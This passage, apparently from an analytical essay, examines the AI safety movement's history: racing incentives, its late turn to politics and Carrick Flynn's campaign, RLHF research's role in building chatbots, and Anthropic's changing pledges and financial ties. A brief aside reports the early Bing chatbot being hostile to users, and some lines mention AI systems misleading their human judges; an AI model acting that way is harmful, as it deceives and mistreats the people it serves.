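If there is no danger, each player does better by building, whatever the rival does, so the situation is a true arms race. If destruction is certain, each does better by holding back, whatever the rival does. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each does better by copying the other, so both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do so.

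The same numbers give the switching points. If the chance of destruction is *p*, building alone is worth 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 45%. Against a rival who builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p*, which is worse than −10 once *p* exceeds 90%. Grace invented the payoffs, so these percentages aren't real-world estimates. But the model shows that the most pessimistic people had the least reason to treat a race as inevitable. If they were right, their rivals also had a strong reason to stop, and mainly needed to understand the danger.

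Grace built a more detailed model to show that a low chance of catastrophe doesn't by itself justify racing. In one version, AI that nobody has aligned has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival is already racing. The player still does best to put everything into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer.

She also suspected less respectable motives. Some people hoped that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, some found building minds fascinating, and some disliked conflict with friends at AI companies. The last of these is close to a conflict of interest. She presented these motives as things that had come up in conversation, not as findings, and acknowledged that she had seen only her own part of a large community.

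Someone who had read an early draft later recalled a large shift in strategy around the time Grace published it, with slowing AI becoming a much more common goal. It is hard to know how much she contributed to this shift, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, and many people who had never heard of her began worrying about AI that winter.

### Distrust, taste and political skill

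Three of the 17 experts McLean interviewed said the movement had underestimated the public and the possibility of passing laws. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, blamed a general mistrust of government among rationalists (the community around LessWrong), too little faith in people's ability to solve coordination problems, and a dislike of "consensus views". Holly Elmore's explanation was that people in the movement unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. She also objected to their hope of influencing AI through private deals with companies.

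Elmore leads a campaign group, so she has her own reason to think campaigning was what the movement lacked. But none of these causes is urgency. Mistrust of government and dislike of consensus fit insularity, because a group can keep such attitudes for years if its members mostly talk to one another. A reader of the interviews blamed the neglect largely on a mistake by Yudkowsky. If others adopted his pessimism without examining it, the neglect would be partly a case of deference. Bernardi's account is compatible with this, because people who already mistrust governments will readily accept an admired writer's view that politics is hopeless.

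The same reader also offered the best defence of the old priorities. The reader guessed that early rationalists were "nerds" whose political aptitude was perhaps 1.5 standard deviations below average, which would put a typical member in the bottom 7% of the population. On this view, they would probably have failed at politics and might have caused more accidents like the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which the reader said led to OpenAI, so it made sense to wait until the movement attracted people with political talent.

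The figure is as much a joke as an estimate, but the argument is sound within limits, since a mathematician with no feel for politics should usually do mathematics. The argument justifies an individual's choice of work better than a funder's, because Open Philanthropy could have hired experienced lobbyists from the mid-2010s. It also doesn't justify telling others that politics was hopeless. And if a movement's culture puts off people with political talent, it may wait a long time for them to arrive.

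### Two opposite effects of a short deadline

Belief that AI is near could push people towards politics or away from it. Someone who expects dangerous systems in five years may turn to governments because nobody else can stop the companies in time. Someone else with the same forecast may give up on politics because laws take longer than that. Since urgency could explain both neglect of politics and engagement with it, neither is evidence for the urgency explanation unless its defenders say in advance which effect they expect.

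If urgency explained the neglect, we would expect some people to have turned down political work because it would come too late, and a few of them to have said so in writing. The closest thing in Grace's essay is the complaint that slowing AI is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". She also quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that if the leading companies held back, others would destroy the world a year or two afterwards. Both arguments depend on how many competitors there are and how fast they catch up, so they would apply equally if the leading companies were not going to build AI capable of destroying the world until 2060.

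People who expected AI to come late are a better test of whether urgency kept the movement out of politics. They had time for a long campaign, so if urgency was the cause, they should have been lobbying in 2015. Around 2020, for example, Open Philanthropy's staff thought human-level AI was probably about 30 years away, but the funder still put its AI policy money mainly into research and training. That suggests some other cause, although a funder that expected to have 30 years may also have felt no need to start campaigning yet.

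A researcher could test whether urgency later pushed people towards governments by tracking the job changes of people who recorded forecasts before ChatGPT. If those whose forecasts had shortened moved into policy sooner than colleagues whose forecasts hadn't, urgency was probably a reason. Moves after November 2022 are much less informative, because widespread news coverage of AI could also have prompted them.

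### Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress

When effective altruists entered electoral politics in 2022, they chose Carrick Flynn, a policy expert with almost no political experience, as their candidate. Flynn had worked at Bostrom's institute and at CSET, co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, and written about superintelligent AI with Bostrom. He ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon and campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics, so the race is evidence about the movement's political skill rather than its message on AI.

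Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried through Protect Our Future, a super PAC, which may spend without limit but may not coordinate with the candidate. It spent $10,452,690 supporting Flynn and $935,705 opposing other candidates, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*. It also funded Justice Unites Us, a group whose announced mission was to support Asian Americans in politics. That group's only independent expenditure by early June was $846,000 for Flynn, who is white, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022). A committee close to the House Democratic leadership added nearly $1 million. Flynn's own campaign spent $1,147,786, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*. The total is roughly $14 million.

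He lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who won about twice as many votes. Early returns had her ahead by 41% to 19%, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas Despite $13 Million* (2022). Klee, a sympathiser, wrote in *How to win an election* that effective altruism had "spectacularly fumbled its first foray into electoral politics".

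*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, the main post-mortem on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributed Flynn's defeat to mostly avoidable weaknesses. He had few local political connections and little practice at talking like a politician. He had moved back to Oregon only in 2020 and had voted in two of the previous 30 elections. The author still guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to a community and practised. That would be an extraordinary rate for any group, and the guess suggests that some effective altruists still underestimated how hard elections are.

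Carol Greenough, who co-chaired the county Democratic campaign committee and had helped run a forum where Flynn spoke, gave a harsher account in the comments. She said voters couldn't tell who he was despite heavy advertising. His website said he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, and people asked her what he had actually done. Federal records showed fewer than ten donations to him from Oregonians outside his family, against more than 750 for Salinas. She put the cost at $1,200 a vote.

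Greenough evidently preferred Salinas, but anyone could check the donations, which were a warning outside donors could have seen. A participant in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* had cited a 2017 study by the political scientist Adam Bonica on the strong link between early fundraising and success in primaries. The study was a poor guide to this race because money from one billionaire isn't a sign of existing support, as money from local donors partly is.

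The spending also provoked opposition. In April, when the House leadership's committee backed Flynn, six of his rivals jointly objected, and Oregon's Senator Jeff Merkley called the committee's intervention "flat-out wrong", according to Willamette Week's *Candidates for Oregon's New Congressional Seat Agree on One Thing* (2022). Bold PAC, which supports Hispanic Democrats, then spent at least $1 million on Salinas. The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought Flynn had been unlucky, because Salinas happened to be the group's only good chance of gaining a seat that year. Another commenter replied that Bold PAC's spending looked like retaliation, because it began nine days after the leadership's committee started buying advertisements for Flynn. If so, an experienced campaign manager might have predicted it.

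Protect Our Future also ran advertisements calling Salinas a drug company lobbyist. A forum user who traced the claim's sources found that one of her 11 lobbying clients in 2014 was probably Express Scripts, which manages prescription benefits, and that the company had given her $250 in 2018. The advertisements dismayed several effective altruists, one of whom suspected that Bankman-Fried's money had hired consultants whom nobody supervised. If so, this was a failure of oversight like those at Effective Ventures, and had little to do with knowing how to win elections.

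According to the post-mortem, the other candidates Bankman-Fried backed all had more political experience than Flynn, and several had won their primaries or were likely to. Opponents called them tools of the crypto industry too, but the charge mostly failed. This supports the inexperience explanation, though the comparison is rough, because they received much less of his money and he may have chosen them partly because they were already likely to win.

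Urgency had little to do with it. The author defended Flynn's decision not to seek local office first by arguing that congressional seats rarely fall vacant, but that deadline came from the electoral calendar. There is better evidence of group pressure. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that leaders would severely punish anyone who criticised Flynn during the race. A commenter on *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* disagreed and did not expect a critic with solid arguments to suffer much, but accepted that weak arguments for Flynn met less resistance than weak arguments against him. The same discussion included a warning against learning too much from one uncertain result, and a reminder that some of the movement's political analysts had thought early donations worthwhile.

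Two months later, *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* argued that the movement should stop running its own candidates and try to influence people already in office. Greenough had similarly recommended, from experience, working with committee chairs, who control the agenda. Even if the candidate had won, he would have had little power over pandemic policy as a freshman member of Congress.

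### The laws of 2025 and 2026

Three years after Flynn's defeat, the movement and its allies were getting laws passed. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments for 2026. Earlier, in July 2025, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Public campaigning grew too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity close to the movement, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, signed by people ranging from leading computer scientists to Steve Bannon. There were also setbacks, including an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

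Fear that advanced AI was near had grown since Karnofsky's estimate in 2016, and by 2025 prominent members of the movement were publishing scenarios in which it arrived within a few years. The movement's political results improved as this fear grew, which suggests that urgency does not generally make people worse at politics or keep them out of it.

This is weak evidence, because so much else changed. ChatGPT had made voters and legislators care about AI, and a bill that legislators would probably have ignored in 2016 could get a hearing in 2025. The movement had more money and more people with experience of government. Some companies also wanted certain laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Other parts of the industry were spending heavily on the opposite side. Leading the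 Future, a super PAC whose backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI, had started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

Two California bills allow a closer comparison. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose models caused serious harm. A year later he signed another bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Groups with ties to the movement co-sponsored both. Neither beliefs about when AI would arrive nor Wiener's skill can have changed enough in twelve months to explain the different outcomes. The second bill required much less, and it drew on a report by experts Newsom appointed after the veto. Its supporters may have learned from their defeat, which would support the inexperience explanation, or they may have settled for what the governor and the companies would accept.

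The number of laws passed also doesn't show whether they are good laws. In *How to change a changing world*, Ngo argued that a movement operating on this scale needs different skills from those needed to build a charity, because bad regulation can do great harm, whereas a failed start-up just closes. He gave the example of environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and, in his view, made climate change worse. AI rules could similarly obstruct safety techniques or concentrate power over AI in too few hands. It is too early to say that the movement has become good at politics by this standard, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

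## Safety researchers' support for AI companies

Few people in the movement lobbied governments, but many took jobs at the companies building the technology they feared. Richard Ngo worked at two of them, DeepMind and then OpenAI. In a later part of *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, he argues that people working in the name of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) gave those companies much of what they needed to build chatbots and race one another.

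### Ngo's argument

By Ngo's account, the movement planned to make alignment advance faster than capabilities, meaning the range of things AI systems can do. He thinks the plan failed like this:

1. As effective altruism became more influential in the field, researchers increasingly justified their projects by the good they expected them to do for the world.
2. Claims of this kind are easy to bend. They compare the real world with an imagined one in which the researcher did something else, and nobody can check the imagined one. Someone who wants a prestigious job can usually think of a future in which taking it helps.
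3. Colleagues who noticed weak arguments rarely said so in public. Many were afraid to criticise powerful people, and the community expected its members to treat bad reasoning as an honest mistake.
4. With nobody separating sincere arguments from convenient ones, almost any work at an AI company could count as safety research.

Ngo calls this outcome "pessimization", his term for when people tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals. He argues that people who pessimize shouldn't be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, because judging that would take the kind of calculation he thinks misled everyone else. He also doesn't allege a conspiracy, since he thinks alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of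 their size.

### Human feedback and the first chatbots

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from an AI system, and a second system learns to predict which answers they prefer. The original system is then trained to give answers that the second system scores highly. Paul Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2017 that this worked on simple simulated tasks. Christiano saw it as a step towards supervising AI whose work people can't judge unaided. One method for doing this, called debate, has two AI systems argue and a person pick the winner.

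Researchers at OpenAI then applied human feedback to language models, ending with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capabilities would have done very little differently in these papers.

He has a similar complaint about WebGPT, a project to let language models browse the internet. John Schulman, a founding member of OpenAI, was working on it when Ngo joined the company in 2021. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, on the grounds that a model that can look things up should be more honest. That framing attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. Someone who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and he understands that it inherited much of WebGPT's code.

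The same thing happened at DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and persuaded it to take language models seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant so that its researchers would have one to align. By 2022, people who described their work as alignment had been central to building ChatGPT-like systems at all three companies.

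The common excuse that somebody else would have built the technology anyway is weaker if researchers at rival companies could have coordinated. Suppose three researchers at rival companies each believe that the other two are about to release a chatbot. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would change nothing. But if all three belong to the same movement and read the same forum, they could agree to wait. Such an agreement couldn't have delayed chatbots forever, because Google had built a capable one called LaMDA by early 2022 without using human feedback. But Google hadn't released LaMDA to the public, and the rush began only after ChatGPT succeeded.

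### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had no interest in the harder problems that would follow, such as systems that learn to mislead the people judging them. He argued that getting the basic method to work made those problems concrete. He also argued that debate and similar proposals rely on the same techniques, and that a safety community that avoided everything useful would never learn to build anything.

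He thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them.

In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano also estimated the harm from his work on human feedback and early language models. He guessed that this work put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two guesses are at least consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

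Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success was due to human feedback. Christiano found the figure unreasonable, but the two meant different things by investment. Habryka was counting all the money going into AI that year, which he put at $200–500 billion. His $10 billion was therefore an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept.

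They still disagreed about how long withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI. Christiano thought 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Both figures were guesses, but they are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Apart from the delay, Habryka worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, and he expected both to be less careful than the laboratories already in the lead.

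The technical question was whether ChatGPT needed human feedback at all. Christiano thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good example conversations, because what mattered was a free, convenient product that showed people how far language models had come. The evidence against him is suggestive but weak:

- OpenAI had reported that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. But OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please those raters, as the safety researcher Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo. Ngo accepted that allowing for this might shrink the advantage a good deal.
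- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, apparently did without human feedback and was often hostile to users in early 2023. Habryka took this as evidence that imitation wasn't good enough. Others in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback did not.

Ngo objects to how Christiano argued as much as to his conclusion. The original version of the defence didn't mention ChatGPT in its main text, and it didn't discuss the InstructGPT result, which Christiano had helped to publish. Ngo infers that Christiano was defending his past self. That would be an ordinary conflict of interest, because few people can judge their own life's work neutrally, but it doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. Habryka also had a position to defend, since he had argued for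 two years that human feedback would help companies sell AI.

Two facts count against the idea that Christiano was mainly rationalising. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, before ChatGPT made it famous, to do theoretical research at a small organisation. Yudkowsky, who disagreed with him about most things, had also praised an early paper in this line of work because its researchers expected their method to break down under pressure and measured when it did. When a reader showed Ngo this praise, he said it moved him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that only looked bad in hindsight.

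### Speeding up now to slow down later

Christiano also made what people in the field call the overhang argument. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computing power, that developers could suddenly apply to AI. If researchers hold back today, the argument goes, the stock will grow and progress will be more abrupt when somebody uses it, so it may be safer to make some progress early.

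Ngo thinks this reasoning let people justify accelerating whatever they were working on, because each assumed that some other shortage would keep overall progress slow. But safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, until someone in the movement was trying to relieve almost every shortage. The last exception was computer hardware, which was also attracting heavy investment. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

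One defender replied that Ngo had misunderstood the claim. Everyone agreed that work on capabilities would bring dangerous AI sooner. Its defenders hoped that the most dangerous period, when systems are nearly able to take over, would last longer because less hardware would exist when it began.

The disagreement depends on whether early AI successes increase the supply of computing power, as an invented example shows. Suppose the supply doubles every year, and each doubling halves the time AI takes to pass through the dangerous stretch. If the stretch would last 12 months starting in year five, then after a two-year delay there would be four times as much computing power and the stretch would last only three months. Hurrying therefore adds nine months when they matter most. But suppose early successes lead investors to quadruple the computing power available in year five. Then the stretch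 lasts three months even without the delay, and it starts two years sooner.

ChatGPT's effect on investment suggests that the less comforting version is closer to the truth, although nobody has measured how much of the hardware boom would have happened without it. The argument was also dangerous for AI company employees to rely on, because it let them conclude that the work they were already doing was good for safety, and its supporters seldom said in advance what evidence would change their minds.

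### Why Ngo believed Altman

Sam Altman also made the overhang argument. Ngo remembers hearing him say, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the danger from a later surge in computing power. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power, the supposed source of the danger. He says he had been "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman at his word. He adds that Altman's voice and manner convey great sincerity, which makes it easy for people who work with him to explain away the discrepancies.

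This is a clear first-hand account of deference, but Ngo also describes motives other than deference. Prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing the retrospective, he discovered that he had once voted strongly against a forum post by the researcher Adam Shimi, one of the few before ChatGPT to raise the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he did so because he feared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. The vote is better evidence than his memories because it dates from the time, but his reason for it is still a recollection.

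Not everyone at OpenAI deferred. In a reply to Ngo, a researcher who had been on its reinforcement learning team said they had told everyone involved that the honesty argument for WebGPT was obviously bad. The researcher also remembered calling the overhang argument a terrible idea, and saying "i told you so" when OpenAI began investing heavily in chips. These objections seem to have been internal, so outsiders deciding whether to trust the company probably didn't hear them.

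At DeepMind, the pressure to keep quiet was more formal. A former member of its communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, wrote that the company monitored what its researchers said in public and responded to controversy with a stern email or a meeting. When researchers were asked about human extinction, the company guided them to dismiss it as science fiction alarmism. According to the former employee, changing this took months of internal campaigning, and the fault lay with middle managers who knew too little about the technology, rather than with the company's leaders. An employee under this pressure might say nothing in public for years even if they didn't defer to anyone's views.

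Readers also disagreed about whether working at an AI company helps or hurts a person's standing in the community. One thought the community listens to people who have worked at these companies and ignores equally good researchers who haven't. Habryka replied that in his own circle, such work badly damages a person's reputation. Both may be right about the people they know, and the movement may contain several closed groups with opposite prejudices.

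### Early dates and bigger models

Ngo thinks urgency played a part. He suspects that, for many readers, the first step towards clearer thinking is to "panic less about short timelines". This advice is about the present, and his historical explanation is mostly about fear, prestige and loose reasoning. But his history contains some of the best evidence for the urgency explanation in any of the five cases, because it compares people in the same network who disagreed about timelines.

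Around 2018, Amodei wrote a long private document arguing that ever larger amounts of computing would lead to AI as general as human intelligence. In 2019 Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, gave a talk there suggesting that such AI might be about six years away. Ngo recalls that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was almost the only other person there who was sympathetic. Amodei led the scaling up of OpenAI's models to GPT-3. Legg started a secretive team at DeepMind to build general AI, and some of Ngo's friends there called it the "danger team". Christiano, who had argued that the transition to powerful AI would be gradual, told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

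The urgency explanation predicts this, but another belief could also account for it. Someone who thinks general AI requires little more than large neural networks will expect it soon and also see the most to gain from building a larger network. The reasons people gave at the time weren't mainly about when general AI would arrive, either. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. A document in which Amodei proposed skipping some safety work because time was short would be far stronger evidence for the urgency explanation, but Ngo doesn't cite one.

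### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, gave the most thorough reply to Ngo. He said he would have made most of Christiano's choices in the same circumstances, so if those choices made the world worse, he ought to change what he does, but he wasn't convinced that they had. He argued that any real progress on alignment makes AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A link between safety work and sales therefore doesn't prove that the safety work was a mistake.

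Marks also thought the situation could be much worse. AI systems might have had no written reasoning for people to monitor, or might have been useless for any task without a checkable answer. He hopes that each generation of AI will be safe and useful enough to help people make the next one safe.

Ngo answered that nobody can reliably measure how close an AI system is to being able to take over, so a company could believe this plan was working until it failed. He attributed much of the good news to luck. He compared the race to build AI to the arms build-up before the First World War, when each country's leaders had reasons that seemed sensible to them.

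Marks liked the analogy, but thought it was mainly a criticism of people who want their own company to win. He wasn't sure that it applied to someone like an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps the army to fight. He said he wanted Anthropic's competitors to read his research, which he wouldn't want if he were mainly trying to help Anthropic win. He added that he had been publishing less recently, which was "maybe a bad sign". Ngo extended the engineer example to a peace movement in which some of the leaders took such jobs. He argued that the movement could no longer tell its sincere members from those making excuses for work they wanted to do anyway.

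Another reader defended joining AI companies, arguing that if everyone worried about extinction had refused to work on AI 15 years ago, Google, Facebook and university researchers would still have developed it, only more slowly. In this reader's view, no head of a leading company would then have warned about the danger when it was close, and anyone who took the warning to the Senate would have looked like a crank.

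This is a reasonable argument for having some safety-minded people in charge of AI companies, but it doesn't establish how many there should be or what they should do there. A third reader guessed that about 90% of Anthropic's staff work on capabilities, and thought that if most of its safety-minded people had stayed outside, the world might have several more independent research groups and larger safety teams at other companies. On that view, founding Anthropic was a bet that its leaders would later use their power well enough to make up for leaving alignment further behind capabilities. The reader regarded the movement's drift toward this bet, and away from trying to advance alignment faster than capabilities, as a warning sign.

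### What Anthropic promised

Many people in the movement once believed that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the most advanced systems and study them. The company encouraged this impression. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until after ChatGPT came out. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. But in June 2024, the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and advertised it as outperforming competitors' models.

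Stating a wish is weaker than promising never to lead, though critics often call this a broken promise. Ngo argues more carefully that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began advancing them. Ngo wrote that no employee had publicly resigned over the change.

People who relied on the impression also made a mistake by not getting it in writing. An experienced negotiator would probably have asked Anthropic exactly what it was promising and how anyone would know if it stopped. Open Philanthropy's published case for its 2017 grant to OpenAI had a similar gap. The failure to get Anthropic's position in writing is the clearest sign of governance inexperience in this case, and it applies to the company's supporters more than to its managers.

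Anthropic did put a different commitment in writing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, said the company would pause development of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports and public plans for improving safety. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while AI was advancing quickly and its rivals were pressing ahead.

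Kaplan's reason resembles Katja Grace's arms-race game, where a player facing a moderate danger does best to hold back if the other player does and to build if the other builds. That supports promising to pause if others pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised unconditionally in 2023, when it already had rivals. A pledge to pause is easy to keep until the company has a reason to pause, so it was always going to be tested when it was hard to keep. The critic of the 2017 grant had given the same warning about unenforceable promises.

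Urgency is part of Kaplan's explanation, because he mentioned the speed of progress, but competitors matter more. A company with no rivals could pause however fast the technology was moving, whereas reckless rivals would create the same dilemma even if powerful AI were 30 years away.

Ngo recommends that people state what their decisions depend on and say publicly when they have changed their minds. By this standard, Anthropic handled the written policy better than the unwritten understanding. It published the old policy, the new one and its reasons for the change, so critics could compare them.

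The charge that the movement is trusting Anthropic as it once trusted OpenAI has some merit. People trusted the founders of both companies, who talked seriously about the risks, and each company later loosened a restraint that its supporters had valued. Ngo adds that Amodei's work at OpenAI helped start the race that Anthropic now gives as its reason for competing. But he credits Anthropic with holding back Claude in 2022 and standing up to the Trump administration, and he counts the second as one of the few clear examples of integrity in the field.

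Ngo's evidence about Amodei's motives should also be treated with caution. He originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. He had inferred this from the fact that Amodei was its senior author. Readers then told him that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. To his credit, Ngo withdrew the claim, but the mistake shows that even an outsider who used to work at the same company can easily misread the motive behind a public decision.

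### Shares, donations and jobs

The movement's financial ties to Anthropic go back to the company's first year. In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million from investors including Dustin Moskovitz, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, whose lending had helped start Alameda Research. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022. FTX invested $500 million of that, and after it went bankrupt its estate sold the stake for about $1.3 billion.

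People have also moved between the movement's institutions and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who arranged the 2017 grant to OpenAI, joined Anthropic in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. In 2023 Anthropic named the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. They included Christiano and Zachary Robinson, who was then running the American half of Effective Ventures. The trustees own no shares, which avoids a direct financial conflict. But the trust exists to hold the company to its mission, and it might have been more independent if its members had had fewer ties to the movement.

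The largest sums are still to come. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He said that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Many of these people came from effective altruism or are sympathetic to it, so charities working on AI safety can expect a good part of the money.

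Such a pledge reduces the donors' personal gain, though a founder with $5 billion who gives away 80% still keeps $1 billion. It also gives recipients a stake in the company, because a charity hoping for a gift of Anthropic shares would receive less if the company paused and its value fell. One of Ngo's readers asked who would get the money if Anthropic gave away $5 billion the following year, and predicted that it would go to people who courted the donors or already had status. That sum is about 30 times what Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave away. Ngo also argues that the movement wrongly treats generosity as evidence of integrity, although Bankman-Fried showed that a person can be generous without having integrity.

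The incentives don't have to involve Anthropic's money directly. Jan Kulveit, who helps run a research group in Prague, wrote that at a retreat in early 2023 its members noticed several simple ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem in writing. They published nothing about these ideas and went on studying other questions. He thought the group would probably have grown and become better known if it had pursued them. Instead, it struggled for the next two years to find funding and keep its staff, though its funding improved in 2026. He argues that nobody gets credit for choosing not to advance capabilities, and that people's beliefs gradually shift towards whatever is rewarded. In his account, this can happen without anyone being dishonest or even knowing that their judgment has changed.

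People with a financial stake in an AI company sometimes speak out anyway. Marks, writing under his own name as an Anthropic employee, said that speeding up one's preferred AI developer was very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. The better options he listed included independent research groups, government institutes and safety teams at AI companies. He also warned job applicants that a company's staff might present the evidence selectively, and advised them to consult thoughtful people who work elsewhere.

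Testing whether these ties changed anyone's judgment of Anthropic would require opinions recorded before the money arrived. Some employees and outside researchers will have written down in 2023 how important they thought the pledge to pause was. If those who later held valuable shares abandoned that view more readily in 2026 than equally well-informed people who held none, conflict of interest would be the likely reason. If both groups changed their minds at about the same rate, the competition that Kaplan described would explain it better.

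## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the table below, "strong" means that documents or testimony tie the explanation to the decision or to the damage it did. "Partial" means the condition existed and probably mattered. "Weak" means the explanation is possible but has little evidence to support it. "Contrary" means the best evidence points against the explanation.

| Case | Urgency | Insularity | Deference | Governance inexperience | Conflict of interest |
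|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | Weak: leaders had nearly four years to check | Partial: the 2018 warnings stopped with a few leaders | Partial: grantees relied on MacAskill's endorsement | Strong: a regulator found missing controls | Partial: leaders' trust grew with his giving |
| 2017 grant to OpenAI | Weak: early dates affected the grant's size, not the checks | Strong: friends' advice largely decided which laboratories qualified | Weak: one newcomer's later recollection | Partial: no published terms or independent review | Partial: close ties, but no proof that they changed the decision |
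| Altman's dismissal | Contrary: Sutskever blamed inexperience for the rush | Weak: two of the four votes came from outside the movement | Partial: Sutskever took Murati's word | Strong: he didn't call the people his memo named | Contrary: he put about $4 billion in shares at risk |
| Late turn to policy | Weak: a funder that expected AI late did little lobbying either | Partial: shared mistrust of government | Weak: Yudkowsky's influence is a guess | Partial, in the policy sense: Flynn's campaign | Weak: some people disliked conflict with friends at AI companies |
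| Support for AI companies | Partial: people who expected AI soon led the scaling | Partial: objections seem to have stayed inside OpenAI | Partial: Ngo took Altman at his word | Partial: supporters got no written promise from Anthropic | Partial: jobs and shares at stake, effect untested |

Governance inexperience is the only explanation without a weak or contrary grade, but there are reasons to discount this. Its grade in the policy case reflects inexperience with policy, which takes different skills from running a board. Its two strong grades also come from the two cases that lawyers and officials investigated. Investigators look for missing procedures, which are easy to document, whereas a trustee who silently defers to a friend leaves no record. If a regulator had investigated the 2017 grant for eighteen months, the grades in that row might be different.

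Weak governance is also a different kind of cause from the others, because it lets bad judgments through, whatever produced them, rather than producing them itself. An investigator will therefore find missing controls behind almost any institutional failure.

### Bankman-Fried and Altman

The two most public cases, FTX and OpenAI, look like opposite mistakes. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people ignored a fair amount of evidence against Bankman-Fried, while OpenAI's directors thought they had similar evidence against Altman and acted on it. On this view, the directors had learned the lesson of FTX but still failed. The writer concluded that the movement has no systematic blind spot about shady businessmen, and that the common fault was poor decisions by the people with the most influence.

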